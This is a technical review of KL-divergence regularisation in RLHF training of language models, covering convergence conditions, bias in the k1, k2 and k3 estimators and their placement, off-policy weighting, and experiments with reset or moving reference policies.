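where G limits how far the policy's probabilities can move per unit change in the parameters. The last condition is needed because the opponent moves too. A gradient step improves the policy against the old copy, but the policy then faces the new copy, against which the best reply may be different. The proof bounds the resulting loss by half the product of two distances: how far the policy moved and how far it is from its best reply. G controls how far it moved. The penalty controls the distance from the best reply, because a policy whose KL divergence from its best reply is D has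 an exploitability of at least βD. If βm ≥ G², the progress from the gradient step outweighs the loss.

The required β is very large. In rock-paper-scissors with a reference of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the paper's constants give a minimum of about 13. At that strength the regularised equilibrium is about (0.600, 0.203, 0.197), so training would barely change the policy. For a single choice among 50,272 tokens, the same formulas give a minimum β of about 2.5 billion.

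This condition is sufficient, but training may succeed without it. Tiapkin and colleagues note that a similar algorithm needs no such condition when it updates probabilities directly, and they don't know whether their own condition is an artefact of the proof. In their experiments, exploitability sometimes rose during training when β was small.

The proximal term raises the total penalty in each inner game to β(1 + 1/η), so a small enough η satisfies the condition for any β. In the rock-paper-scissors example at β = 0.5, η would have to be about 0.04. Halving the outer loop's error bound would then require solving 35 inner games.

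### From parameters back to probabilities

The outer loop in Tiapkin and colleagues' proof also needs each inner solution to be accurate in terms of probabilities, with nearly equal payoffs for all responses after both penalties. An optimiser uses only the gradient with respect to the parameters, so the proof assumes gradient compatibility, which means that a small parameter gradient guarantees nearly equal payoffs. The facts-and-explanations model would fail a condition like this, because its gradient is zero while adjusted rewards differ by 0.8 on every prompt.

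For non-tabular policies, Tiapkin and colleagues rely mostly on two other conditions. One, compatible parametrisation, requires that changes in the parameters can reproduce the pattern of payoffs to within some error. That error limits how low the guaranteed bound on exploitability can go.

The other is Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to a small change in each direction of parameter space:

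F = E[∇ ln π(y) ∇ ln π(y)ᵀ]

Every eigenvalue of F must be at least some positive number m_F, which means that every possible parameter change must have a noticeable effect on the probabilities. If M is the largest length of ∇ ln π(y), the paper's constants are G = M and m = βm_F²/(2M²), and the condition βm ≥ G² becomes

β ≥ √2 M²/m_F

The eigenvalues of F sum to at most M², so with d parameters the smallest is at most M²/d. The condition therefore requires β to be at least √2 times the number of parameters. A proximal term can again make up the difference, but the outer loop then converges very slowly. With one million trainable parameters and β = 0.1, η would be about 7 × 10⁻⁸, and halving the outer loop's error bound would take about 20 million solved games.

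Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons to reach an exploitability of ε plus the floor from imperfect compatibility. At ε = 0.01, this means about 100 million comparisons before constants, compared with 10,000 for the single-prompt tabular policy. The theorem also requires the average squared logarithm of the reference policy's smallest response probability to be finite. A transformer with bounded token scores and a maximum response length meets this requirement, though the value can be large.

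Fisher non-degeneracy fails for a standard transformer. An attention layer multiplies its value matrix by an output matrix, so doubling one and halving the other changes no probability, and F has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. The same happens with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains two small matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't apply, although a weaker condition that ignores these harmless directions might be enough. Tiapkin and colleagues used LoRA in their language-model experiment, so the theorem can't explain why Nash Prox beat Online IPO in that experiment.

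## Does the training code optimise the penalty that the theory assumes?

The guarantees so far assume that training can compute the KL divergence exactly. But the divergence is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Training code therefore estimates the penalty from the few responses it samples, and some common ways of doing this optimise a different objective from the one the guarantees assume.

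### Three estimators

Most code uses one of three estimators that John Schulman compared in a 2020 blog post. For a response y drawn from the policy π, let ρ = π₀(y)/π(y). The estimators are

k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½(ln ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

In the first two-response example, the reference gives A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the policy gives each 0.5, and the divergence is 0.51 nats.

| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
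|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.59 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| B | 1.61 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Of the three estimators, only k1 and k3 give the right value on average. Between these two, k3 varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.30 against 1.10 for k1, so it is the best of the three here for monitoring the divergence. But training follows the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average value can have the wrong average gradient.

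### Two places to put the penalty

Code can either subtract the KL estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, as Ziegler and colleagues did with k1, or add it to the loss as a separate term and differentiate it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes the second approach with k3. GRPO scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt.

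To compare the two placements, write the expected value of an estimator k as Σ π(y) k(y). Changing the policy's parameters changes both the probabilities π(y) and the estimates k(y), so the product rule gives two terms:

∇E[k] = E[k ∇ln π(y)] + E[∇k]

Placing k in the reward gives only the first term, and placing it in the loss gives only the second. The loss placement omits the first term because automatic differentiation does not account for how the parameters affect which responses the policy samples.

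For k1, the second term is E[∇ln π(y)]. This is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1, so the term is zero. Hence k1 in the reward gives the full gradient, while k1 as a loss gives no penalty at all. In the example, the expected gradients with respect to the log-odds of B are:

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.549 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.549 |
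| k2 as a loss | 0.549 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.149 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 |

The two k3 gradients add up to the exact one, as the product rule requires. The estimator k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient when used as a loss, because differentiating ½(ln ρ)² gives k1 ∇ln π(y). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss are equivalent when the responses come from the current policy and the whole response counts as one action.

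### What k3 optimises instead

When k3 is used as a loss, its gradient multiplies ∇ln π(y) by 1 − ρ instead of the correct factor, −ln ρ. Liu and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation. If the policy makes a response 10% more likely than the reference does, the factors are nearly equal: k3's is 0.091 and the correct one is 0.095. If the response becomes 20 times as likely, the correct factor is 3.0, but k3's is 0.95 and can never exceed 1. If the response becomes 100 times less likely, the correct factor is −4.6 and k3's is −99. The policy rarely samples such a response, but when it does, the update is very large.

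*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that using k3 as a loss follows, on average, the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π). Training would still end at the reference policy if there were no reward, but with a reward it ends at the optimum for a forward KL penalty instead of at the Gibbs policy.

The forward KL optimum can differ greatly from the Gibbs policy. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, it gives the best response, C, a probability of 47% and has an expected reward of 0.51, compared with 6% and 0.16 for the Gibbs policy. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy has the higher expected reward, 0.97 compared with 0.90. The forward KL penalises overproducing C only weakly but penalises dropping A strongly, so A keeps a probability of 9% at this β, compared with 0.4% under the Gibbs policy. A developer therefore cannot correct for k3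 by multiplying β by a constant.

Placing k3 in the reward is worse. Its expected gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL, and the two almost cancel near the reference. Further away, k3 can push the policy in the wrong direction. If B has a probability of 0.1 under the reference but only 0.001 under the policy, k1 is −4.6, and subtracting it gives B a bonus that helps it recover. But k3 is 94, so subtracting it penalises B even though B is already too rare.

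### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics prompts with β = 0.5, always using responses from the current policy. Runs with k1 as a loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. Using either k2 or k3 as a loss kept the reward below that of the unpenalised run. With k2, the policy stayed closer to the reference, and rewards and response lengths fluctuated less.

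In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every β. Training was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. With k1 as a loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1, and Qwen became unstable at some values.

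Using k1 as a loss has the same effect as subtracting β from every response's advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, no sampled response then has a positive advantage, so each update lowers the probability of the responses in the batch or leaves it unchanged. The k1 term's expected gradient is zero, so its effect cancels out when averaged over infinitely many samples. Shah and colleagues sampled only five responses per prompt, and they suggest that the added variance caused the instability.

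They also compared the two stable choices at β = 0.05. The table shows the average relative improvement in accuracy from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 as a loss.

| Model | Mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that code should use the unbiased gradient by default. Their comparison supports putting k1 in the reward, but it doesn't isolate the effect of bias. The two methods have different optima at the same β, and accuracy was higher at lower β, so part of the gain could come from a different effective penalty strength.

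### Charging a token for what follows

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss treats a response as one action, but code usually works token by token. Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio of the policy's and the reference's probabilities for token t, given the text before it. The divergence for whole responses is the expected sum of these costs. Because an early token influences which later tokens the model will face, its update must include their costs too:

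∇KL = E[Σₜ (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ∇ln π(token t)]

Penalties from before token t drop out because the choice of token t cannot change them. Bai and colleagues call the sum in brackets future KL credit. Tang and Munos arrive at the same formula.

Suppose the first token is X or Y. X always gives a reward of 0.5. After Y, the model chooses a second token, and the reward is 1 if that token is G and 0 otherwise. The reference policy gives X and Y equal probability and gives G a probability of only 1% after Y. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy raises the probability of G after Y to 60%, for an expected reward of 0.6. But the KL divergence for the second token is then 2.09 nats, so the penalty is 0.42. Subtracting it leaves 0.18 for Y, compared with 0.5 for X, so the optimal policy chooses Y 17% of the time.

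If the update penalises each token only for its own log-ratio, the choice between X and Y is based on rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and leaves out the penalty of 0.42. Training then ends with Y at a probability of 62%.

The same problem affects k2 when code computes it for each token and adds up the results. Tang and Munos show that such token-level losses give at best part of the gradient for whole responses. With k3, the result doesn't even match the forward KL for whole responses, because that divergence averages over texts sampled from the reference, whereas the training code averages over texts sampled from the policy. With k1 in the reward, the gradient includes each token's effect on later penalties, as long as the code credits each token with the undiscounted sum of all later rewards and penalties.

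### Responses from an older policy

Large training runs often generate responses with an earlier version of the policy, to avoid waiting for each update. They may also reuse a batch for several updates. In both cases, the policy is updated on samples that don't come from its current distribution. Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it.

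For a whole response, this weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely than the old policy did, the weight is about 21,000. A few responses can then dominate the update, so practical algorithms often weight each token only by its own ratio. This generally biases the gradient, because it doesn't correct for the earlier and later tokens having been sampled from the old policy.

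Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's importance weights apply to a penalty in the reward, but code for a penalty in the loss usually omits them. When k1 is used as a loss, the omission makes a useless term harmful, because its expected gradient is no longer zero and each update lowers the probability of the old policy's responses, whatever the reference policy is.

Shah and colleagues tested the effect of training on old responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, with a β of only 0.005 and three levels of delay between generating responses and training on them. Training was unstable without a penalty. Either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss stabilised it, but k1 as a loss and k3 in the reward did not. In a similar test with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, k1 in the reward again gave higher final accuracy than k3 as a loss.

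Bai and colleagues prove that when the token-wise weights include full future KL credit, the expected update is zero at the exact optimum of the penalised objective and at no other policy, even if the responses come from a mixture of older policies.

The two-token example shows why. At the optimum, the reward minus the cost is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 after Y and G, and 0 − (−0.18) = 0.18 after Y and any other token. The value of Y therefore doesn't depend on how often the old policy chose G. When the first token's cost is included, every path totals 0.40, whether it starts with X or Y, so no token has an advantage and the token-wise weights make the expected update zero.

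Without future credit, the result depends heavily on whether the responses come from an old policy or the current one. If the old policy chose G only 1% of the time after Y, then Y appears to earn 0.01, and training ends with Y at 8%. With responses from the current policy, the same update ends with Y at 62%. With full credit, Y ends at 17% in both cases.

The theorem has four conditions:

- the set of possible responses is finite, and the reference and the current policy give every allowed token a positive probability
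- the old policies can produce every partial response and every next token, and the code has recorded the probabilities they used
- the model can represent the optimum and can adjust the log-odds of each next token independently
- the update is an exact average, with every future cost included in full

Ordinary transformers have too few parameters to set the log-odds independently when responses are long. The theorem also covers only the points where the update is zero, and elsewhere the update's direction can differ from that of the true gradient. For tabular policies, Bai and colleagues separately prove that an idealised continuous version of training converges to the optimum if the probability of sampling each partial response stays above a fixed minimum. For long texts, that minimum would be tiny.

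When Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses up to 16 policy versions old, removing the weights or replacing them with the geometric mean of the token ratios substantially reduced held-out accuracy.

### Bounds, windows and normalised rewards

Proximal KL, the practical algorithm of Bai and colleagues, departs from the exact average in several ways, including by limiting each token's log-ratio to ±0.05. With this limit, the values after Y in the two-token example at β = 0.2 are 0.99 for G and 0.01 for any other token, instead of 0.18 for both. The penalty can no longer grow enough to balance the reward, so with a fixed reference, training would push G toward 100%. Bai and colleagues update the reference often, so that the policy has less time to drift.

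The algorithm can also count future penalties only within a window. A window of one token gives the 62% result above. The window introduces bias but reduces the noise that comes from long sums. Using two frozen checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B, Bai and colleagues compared 16 responses to each of 16 prompts and found that the variance of the summed penalty grew with the length of the window. In some of their training runs, shorter windows gave better results than counting all future penalties.

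Group normalisation also changes the objective, by altering the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The code subtracts the average reward of the responses to a prompt and divides by their standard deviation, but does not rescale the KL penalty. If one of 16 responses is correct, the standard deviation is 0.25, so the division quadruples the reward difference between correct and incorrect answers, which has the same effect as cutting β to a quarter. If eight are correct, the effect is like roughly halving β. The penalty is therefore weakest on prompts where the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, and its strength changes as the model learns. Averaging the loss over all tokens in a batch can also change how much weight each response gets.

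Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, analyse a limit on the log-ratio ℓ of a whole response, which they clip to the range from −τ to τ. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, n prompts and K responses per prompt from the policy under evaluation. With 95% confidence, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most

(1 + 2βτ) a + (reward-model error) + β E[max(|ℓ| − τ, 0)], where a = √(2.19/n) + √(2.19/(nK))

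The part containing a is sampling error and shrinks as n grows. The last part is β times the average amount that clipping removes, and more data does not reduce it. A smaller τ reduces the sampling error but removes more of the penalty. To balance the two, Tang and colleagues recommend setting τ so that clipping affects a fraction 2a of the responses. With four responses per prompt, this fraction is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 4.4% for 10,000.

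This bound describes how accurately the code measures a given policy's objective. It does not show where training ends, because clipping can also change which policy scores best. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the policy that always answers C has a true objective of −1.30, compared with 0.099 for the Gibbs policy. Clipping at τ = 1 reduces the penalty for always answering C from 2.30 to 0.5, which raises that policy's objective to 0.5, while the Gibbs policy's clipped objective is 0.12. Calibrating τ for accurate measurement therefore does not ensure that training optimises toward the right policy.

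### Errors that more samples cannot remove

Tang and Munos ran a small tabular experiment that separates noise from bias. They started from the reference policy, trained with a reward and a KL penalty, and measured how far the trained policy was from the Gibbs policy in divergence. With the correct gradient, this divergence fell as they used more samples per update. With k3 as a loss, the divergence levelled off because the policy was converging to the forward KL optimum.

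By the same test, the high variance of k1 in the reward is noise, and so is the variance of a long sum of future penalty terms. A larger batch reduces both. Under a fixed penalty, using k3 as a loss, omitting future penalty terms, reusing old samples without reweighting them, clipping, and normalising by group each generally move the optimum, however large the batch. With samples from the current policy, k1 as a loss adds noise and also removes the penalty, so training targets the policy that maximises reward alone.

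Several of these biases matter less when the reference moves. At a fixed point of complete replacement, the policy is its own reference, so all the log-ratios are zero. k1 in the reward, k2 as a loss and k3 in either place then contribute nothing to the expected update. A biased penalty can therefore change the path and speed of training, but not which policies are fixed points. For example, exact whole-response steps with k3 as a loss still approach the reward maximiser. At β = 0.5 they raise C to 47% and then 77%, compared with 6% and 26% for correct steps. Steps so much larger than β would suggest undermine the purpose of a proximal term.

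Old samples remain a problem even with a moving reference, because they can distort the reward part of the update as well as the penalty. If the old policy almost never chose G after Y, an update without future credit would treat Y as worse than X, and re-centring the reference would reinforce that mistake at every step until newer responses corrected it.

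## What happened when language models were trained with a moving reference?

In the exact theory, re-centring a penalty of strength β for i steps gives the same policy as a fixed penalty of strength β/i, so a fixed reference with a suitably weakened penalty should do as well as a moving one. But when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on a summarisation task, the moving reference usually did better. Most other experiments with moving references changed several things at once, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of the reference itself.

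### Resets against a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Instead of human judges, they used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they call the gold model, to compare pairs of summaries. A smaller reward model learned from 278,496 of these comparisons and supplied the training reward. The gold model could then score the finished policies. Its scores only approximate human judgement, but the policies never trained on them directly.

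The runs used GRPO without its normalisation terms and made one update per batch. In the reset runs, the current policy replaced the reference every 200 gradient steps. The baseline kept the supervised model as its reference. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
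| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 percentage points for three of the four models and nothing for the fourth. The 1B Pythia model with resets did better than the 2.8B model with a fixed reference.

A badly chosen β probably doesn't explain this gap, though it could produce one like it. The Pythia 1B experiments included six fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08, and reset penalties from 0.2 to 0.4. After six intervals, these reset penalties correspond to fixed penalties of about 0.033 to 0.067, which are within the range tested. None of the fixed penalties matched the resets.

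The most direct test kept the original model as the reference but weakened the penalty during training, to β/i in interval i. If training solved every interval exactly, this run and the reset run would have the same policy at the end of each interval. In practice, the weakening penalty clearly improved on a constant one for Pythia 1B, but resetting the reference did better still.

After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run with a fixed penalty of 0.06 had similar training rewards. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since six intervals at 0.3 correspond to a fixed penalty of 0.05, which is close to 0.06. However, the gold reward, which measures the quality that the training reward is meant to capture, was significantly higher with resets.

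### Why did resets do better?

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to resets leading the policy to flat solutions. In each interval, the gradient first grew sharply while the reward rose, then shrank after the reward levelled off. As the gradient shrank, small random changes to the weights lowered the reward less. The training reward model also became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's summaries, so the next interval started where the reward was more accurate.

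They also explain that the falling penalty did worse because a weaker penalty toward the original model, unlike a penalty toward the latest policy, does not keep the policy near the good region that training has just found.

In runs of 1,500 steps, longer intervals between resets generally gave better results, as this account predicts. (The team settled on intervals of 200 steps because 400 took too much compute.) These results don't establish the account, because longer intervals also bring training closer to the exact solution before each reset, which could help for reasons unrelated to flatness.

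The falling penalty has another disadvantage when training time is limited. Suppose the previous interval ended exactly at its optimum, and let π\* be the optimum of the next one, which is the same for both methods. By the identity for the Gibbs policy, the two objectives in interval i are

- with a reset: constant − β KL(π ‖ π\*)
- with the falling penalty: constant − (β/i) KL(π ‖ π\*)

The second objective is the first divided by i, apart from a constant. In the sixth interval, its gradient is one sixth as large as the first's, because the pull toward the original model cancels most of the reward gradient, but the sampling noise in the reward gradient doesn't shrink. A run with the falling penalty could therefore make less progress in 200 steps, even though it has the same target. This can't explain the comparison with the constant penalty of 0.06, because those two runs had similar training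 rewards.

The KL estimator may also contribute to the gap. The runs used the standard estimate from TRL, a public training library, and added it to the loss. In TRL's GRPO code this estimate is k3, which leads to the optimum for a forward KL penalty instead of the Gibbs policy. With that penalty, resets are not equivalent to a weaker fixed penalty, even for exact tabular updates. In the three-response example, five re-centred steps at β = 0.5 raise the probability of the best response to 98.5%, but a fixed penalty of 0.1 raises it to only 89%. With the correct gradient, both give 93.9%. Repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would show how much of the gap comes from the estimator.

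Shared weights can also break the equivalence, so the gap has several possible causes. The experiment is good evidence that resets can beat a fixed reference in real training, but much weaker evidence that flatness is the cause.

### Mixed results beyond summarisation

The advantage was much less consistent on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers, so the evaluation was not fully independent of training, even though it used new prompts. Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training.

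| Qwen2.5 model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

For the 1.5B model, they ran the whole pipeline three times, including supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling. Training with resets did worse in two runs and better in one. The averages were 30.6% with resets and 30.4% without, a negligible difference given that individual results ranged from 22% to 42%.

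These runs may have been too short for resets to have much effect. The smallest and largest models trained for at most 500 steps, enough for only two resets at the usual interval of 200 steps. The results still show that resetting the reference does not guarantee a better model.

### Resets in long reasoning runs

Resets have also become part of long training runs for reasoning models. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write out its reasoning, for about 16,000 GPU-hours. It used a version of GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, and programs checked most of the answers. The KL penalty used k3 in the loss and had a strength of only 0.0001.

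The team reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped improving, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each hard reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of each update.

The most informative comparison comes from the start of training. When the team extended the first run, its validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. A second run, with the same settings after a hard reset of both the reference and the optimiser's state, continued to improve. The new reference may not explain the difference, because stale gradient averages in the optimiser could also destabilise training. Separating the two effects would require one run that resets only the reference and another that resets only the optimiser.

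Later runs changed even more. The third run added instruction-following data, and the fourth and fifth penalised answers that did not end properly. The sixth and seventh doubled the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 32 and included two hard resets. The eighth doubled the maximum text length to about 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 responses per prompt.

*Scaling Up RL* reports gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains on test problems reflect the entire training recipe, not the resets alone. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong tags even on easy problems. To decide when to reset, the team used scores on a validation set that included parts of the final benchmarks, so the results on those benchmarks are not fully independent.

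The team reset the reference because the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss as the policy moves away from it. The value of the loss is a poor guide to whether this happens. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group of responses, so the reward part of the loss can be close to zero while its gradient is large. At β = 0.0001, even a true divergence of 100 nats would lower the objective by only 0.01. The penalty computed from the k3 estimate can occasionally be far larger, because a sampled token that is 10,000 times as likely under the reference as under the policy gives a penalty of about 1. Resets may therefore have helped partly by removing occasional extreme updates. Ackermann and colleagues separately object that if the size of the penalty were the main obstacle, a smaller β would solve the problem, and it did not do so in their summarisation runs.

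DeepSeek also used resets when training R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no prior supervised fine-tuning. Every 400 steps, it replaced the reference with the latest policy (*Nature*, 2025). This shows that resets can be part of successful large-scale training, but not how much they contributed.

### Splitting the penalty between two references

He and colleagues first tested their method of splitting a single β between the starting model and the latest policy in PPO, using Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. They trained a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct scoring its answers. The latest policy changed with each batch of new responses. They tested one version without PPO's clipping (Dual-PPO) and one with it (Dual-PPO-Clip).

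| Method | Pull toward starting model | Pull toward latest policy | Average reward | Win rate over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | clipping only | 9.07 | 80.9% |
| Dual-PPO | 0.006 | 0.014 | 9.52 | 88.4% |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 0.009 | 0.001, plus clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% |

The first two columns come from multiplying each method's β by the share assigned to each reference. They show that the fixed penalty was three to five times weaker in the new versions. Exact theory predicts a higher reward from that change alone. The new versions also used three times the learning rate and ran one round of optimisation on each batch instead of four. A fair test would give PPO the same weak fixed penalty and the same optimiser settings.

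Qwen2-72B-Instruct supplied the training reward and also judged the responses for the win rates in this table, so the win rates are not an independent measure either. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's preferences would get both a high reward and a high win rate.

The team's weighted supervised fine-tuning method is called Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR's answers on the helpfulness data beat those of the starting model in 93.2% of comparisons, compared with 86.9% for GRPO and 80.6% for PPO. In a second set of runs, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and GPT-5.1 as the judge, the win rates were 86.5% for DAR, 77.7% for GRPO and 61.7% for PPO. RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others, came closest to DAR in those runs, at 84.5%.

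These gains are on a more independent measure, but much of the improvement may come from the new loss. When He and colleagues optimised the same two-reference objective with an ordinary policy gradient, the reward collapsed during training. Dual-PPO also varied much more between random seeds than DAR did. In the runs judged by GPT-4-Turbo, DAR's fixed penalty was also nominally smaller than GRPO's, at 0.005 against 0.04.

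A weaker fixed penalty can't explain DAR's advantage in every experiment. When the team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR's nominal penalty for moving away from the starting model was 0.25, several times stronger than the baselines' penalties. DAR still won 54.2% of comparisons with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following that corrects for answer length. RLOO won 52.3% and GRPO 50.5%. The advantage is small, but it appears on a test that wasn't used to compute the training reward.

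The claim that DAR achieves a better trade-off between reward and divergence needs more caution. For the baselines, divergence means distance from the starting model, but for DAR, He and colleagues report a weighted average of the divergences from the starting model and the latest policy, with 90% of the weight on the latest policy. The latest policy is always close to the model being trained, so this average can stay small even after the model has moved far from where it started.

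They also varied the share of the penalty assigned to the starting model. Reducing it improved scores but made answers longer. When the share was zero, so that the moving reference completely replaced the starting model, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses failed to end. Keeping a small share was therefore useful in this setup, even though removing it would bring exact training closer to the highest reward.

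### A reference model that corrects answers

A fixed model can also provide a moving target. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) prompted the starting model to correct any mistakes in each of the policy's answers while changing as little as possible. If the corrected answer earned a higher reward, they also trained the policy to imitate it. The starting model stayed fixed, but its corrections changed with the policy because they were edits of the policy's own answers. This is supervised learning on new examples, not a KL penalty toward a recent policy, so the convergence results for re-centring do not apply.

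In PPO runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward levelled off with a fixed KL penalty and eventually collapsed without a penalty. With the corrections, reward and divergence from the starting model both continued to rise. But Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until ordinary PPO began to collapse, then adjusted the KL penalty to restore stability. A lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

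A second experiment tested the method on problems outside the training set. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct was trained on programming problems, with DAPO as the baseline, a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and skips prompts on which every sampled answer gets the same result. Across four Python benchmarks, the model solved an average of 25.2% of problems at the first attempt before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO and 33.0% after training with corrections. The gain over DAPO is 3.7 percentage points, or about 13% in relative terms. The paper reports a relative gain of 30.8% over DAPO, but that figure compares the method with the model before training.

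Some of that gain may come from extra information and computation. The correcting model saw the score of each answer, and the training code also tested the corrected version. Training took 26.3 hours instead of 17.8, an increase of 48%. Giving DAPO the same extra computation would make the comparison fairer. It is also unclear whether the baseline had a fixed penalty, because its listed KL coefficient is 0.01 but DAPO normally omits the penalty.

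### Proximal KL against clipping

Bai and colleagues compared Proximal KL, which regularly updates its reference, with the clipping that GRPO inherits from PPO. None of the methods they tested penalized divergence from the initial model, so the experiments compare two ways of limiting movement from recent policies and do not compare fixed references with moving ones.

In their main experiments, Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on math, either using responses from older versions of the policy or reusing fresh responses for several updates. They measured accuracy on eight sets of math problems and pooled the results. Proximal KL had higher pooled accuracy than GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by up to 2.58 percentage points.

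The gains did not extend to every benchmark. In one comparison using the 4B model, pooled accuracy rose from 47.2% with GRPO to 48.1% with Proximal KL. Accuracy on problems from the 2024 AMC, an American mathematics competition, rose from 33.5% to 39.3%, but accuracy on the 2023 problems fell from 79.2% to 74.8%. The consistent direction across seven comparisons is more convincing than any one of these differences. The results for the 1.7B model are averages over three random seeds.

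With fresh responses and only one update per batch, the two methods had about the same pooled accuracy. This is unsurprising, because a proximal term has less to do when the policy hardly moves between batches. (For this comparison, the team switched off GRPO's clipping as well.)

Gains in training accuracy were larger in a separate experiment, where the model that generated the responses received new weights only once every 64 updates. At 8 billion parameters, Proximal KL reached a smoothed training accuracy of 50% after about 200 updates, while GRPO needed about 640. A plain policy gradient and CISPO, which limits how much weight any token from an older policy can receive, both lost much of their accuracy during training at 8 and 32 billion parameters. Proximal KL kept its gains at all four model sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. These results show faster and more stable learning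 on the training problems. The evidence for better performance on new problems is the smaller gain of up to 2.58 points.

### Earlier resets and averaged references

Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues introduced in 2023, limits drift by moving the policy back, whereas a reference reset allows more drift. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a running average of the policy's weights, periodically sets the policy back to that average, and restarts the average from the initial model.

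In 2024, Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO), which periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues tested it on summarisation and found that it stayed within two percentage points of ordinary DPO for all four models. They suggest that resets help DPO less because it has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

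WARP, from Ramé and colleagues (2024), uses a running average of the policy's weights as the KL reference, so the reference follows the policy gradually instead of in jumps. It then merges several separately trained policies and moves the result part of the way back toward the initial model. This last step loses some reward but keeps the model closer to the initial one, much as a stronger fixed penalty would.

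### What each comparison isolates

The table covers the experiments from 2025 and 2026 that reported results against a baseline or the starting model.

| Experiment | What moved | How often | Measure other than training reward | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, resets | The whole reference | Every 200 gradient steps | Gold reward model for summaries | Effect of resets against a tuned or falling fixed penalty |
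| *Scaling Up RL* | The reference and the optimiser's state | When validation scores fell or stalled | Test problems, some also used to time resets | Effect of the whole recipe |
| He and colleagues, Dual-PPO | One of two references | Each batch of new responses | None in the main comparison, where the training judge also evaluated | Combined effect of a second reference, a weaker fixed penalty and new optimiser settings |
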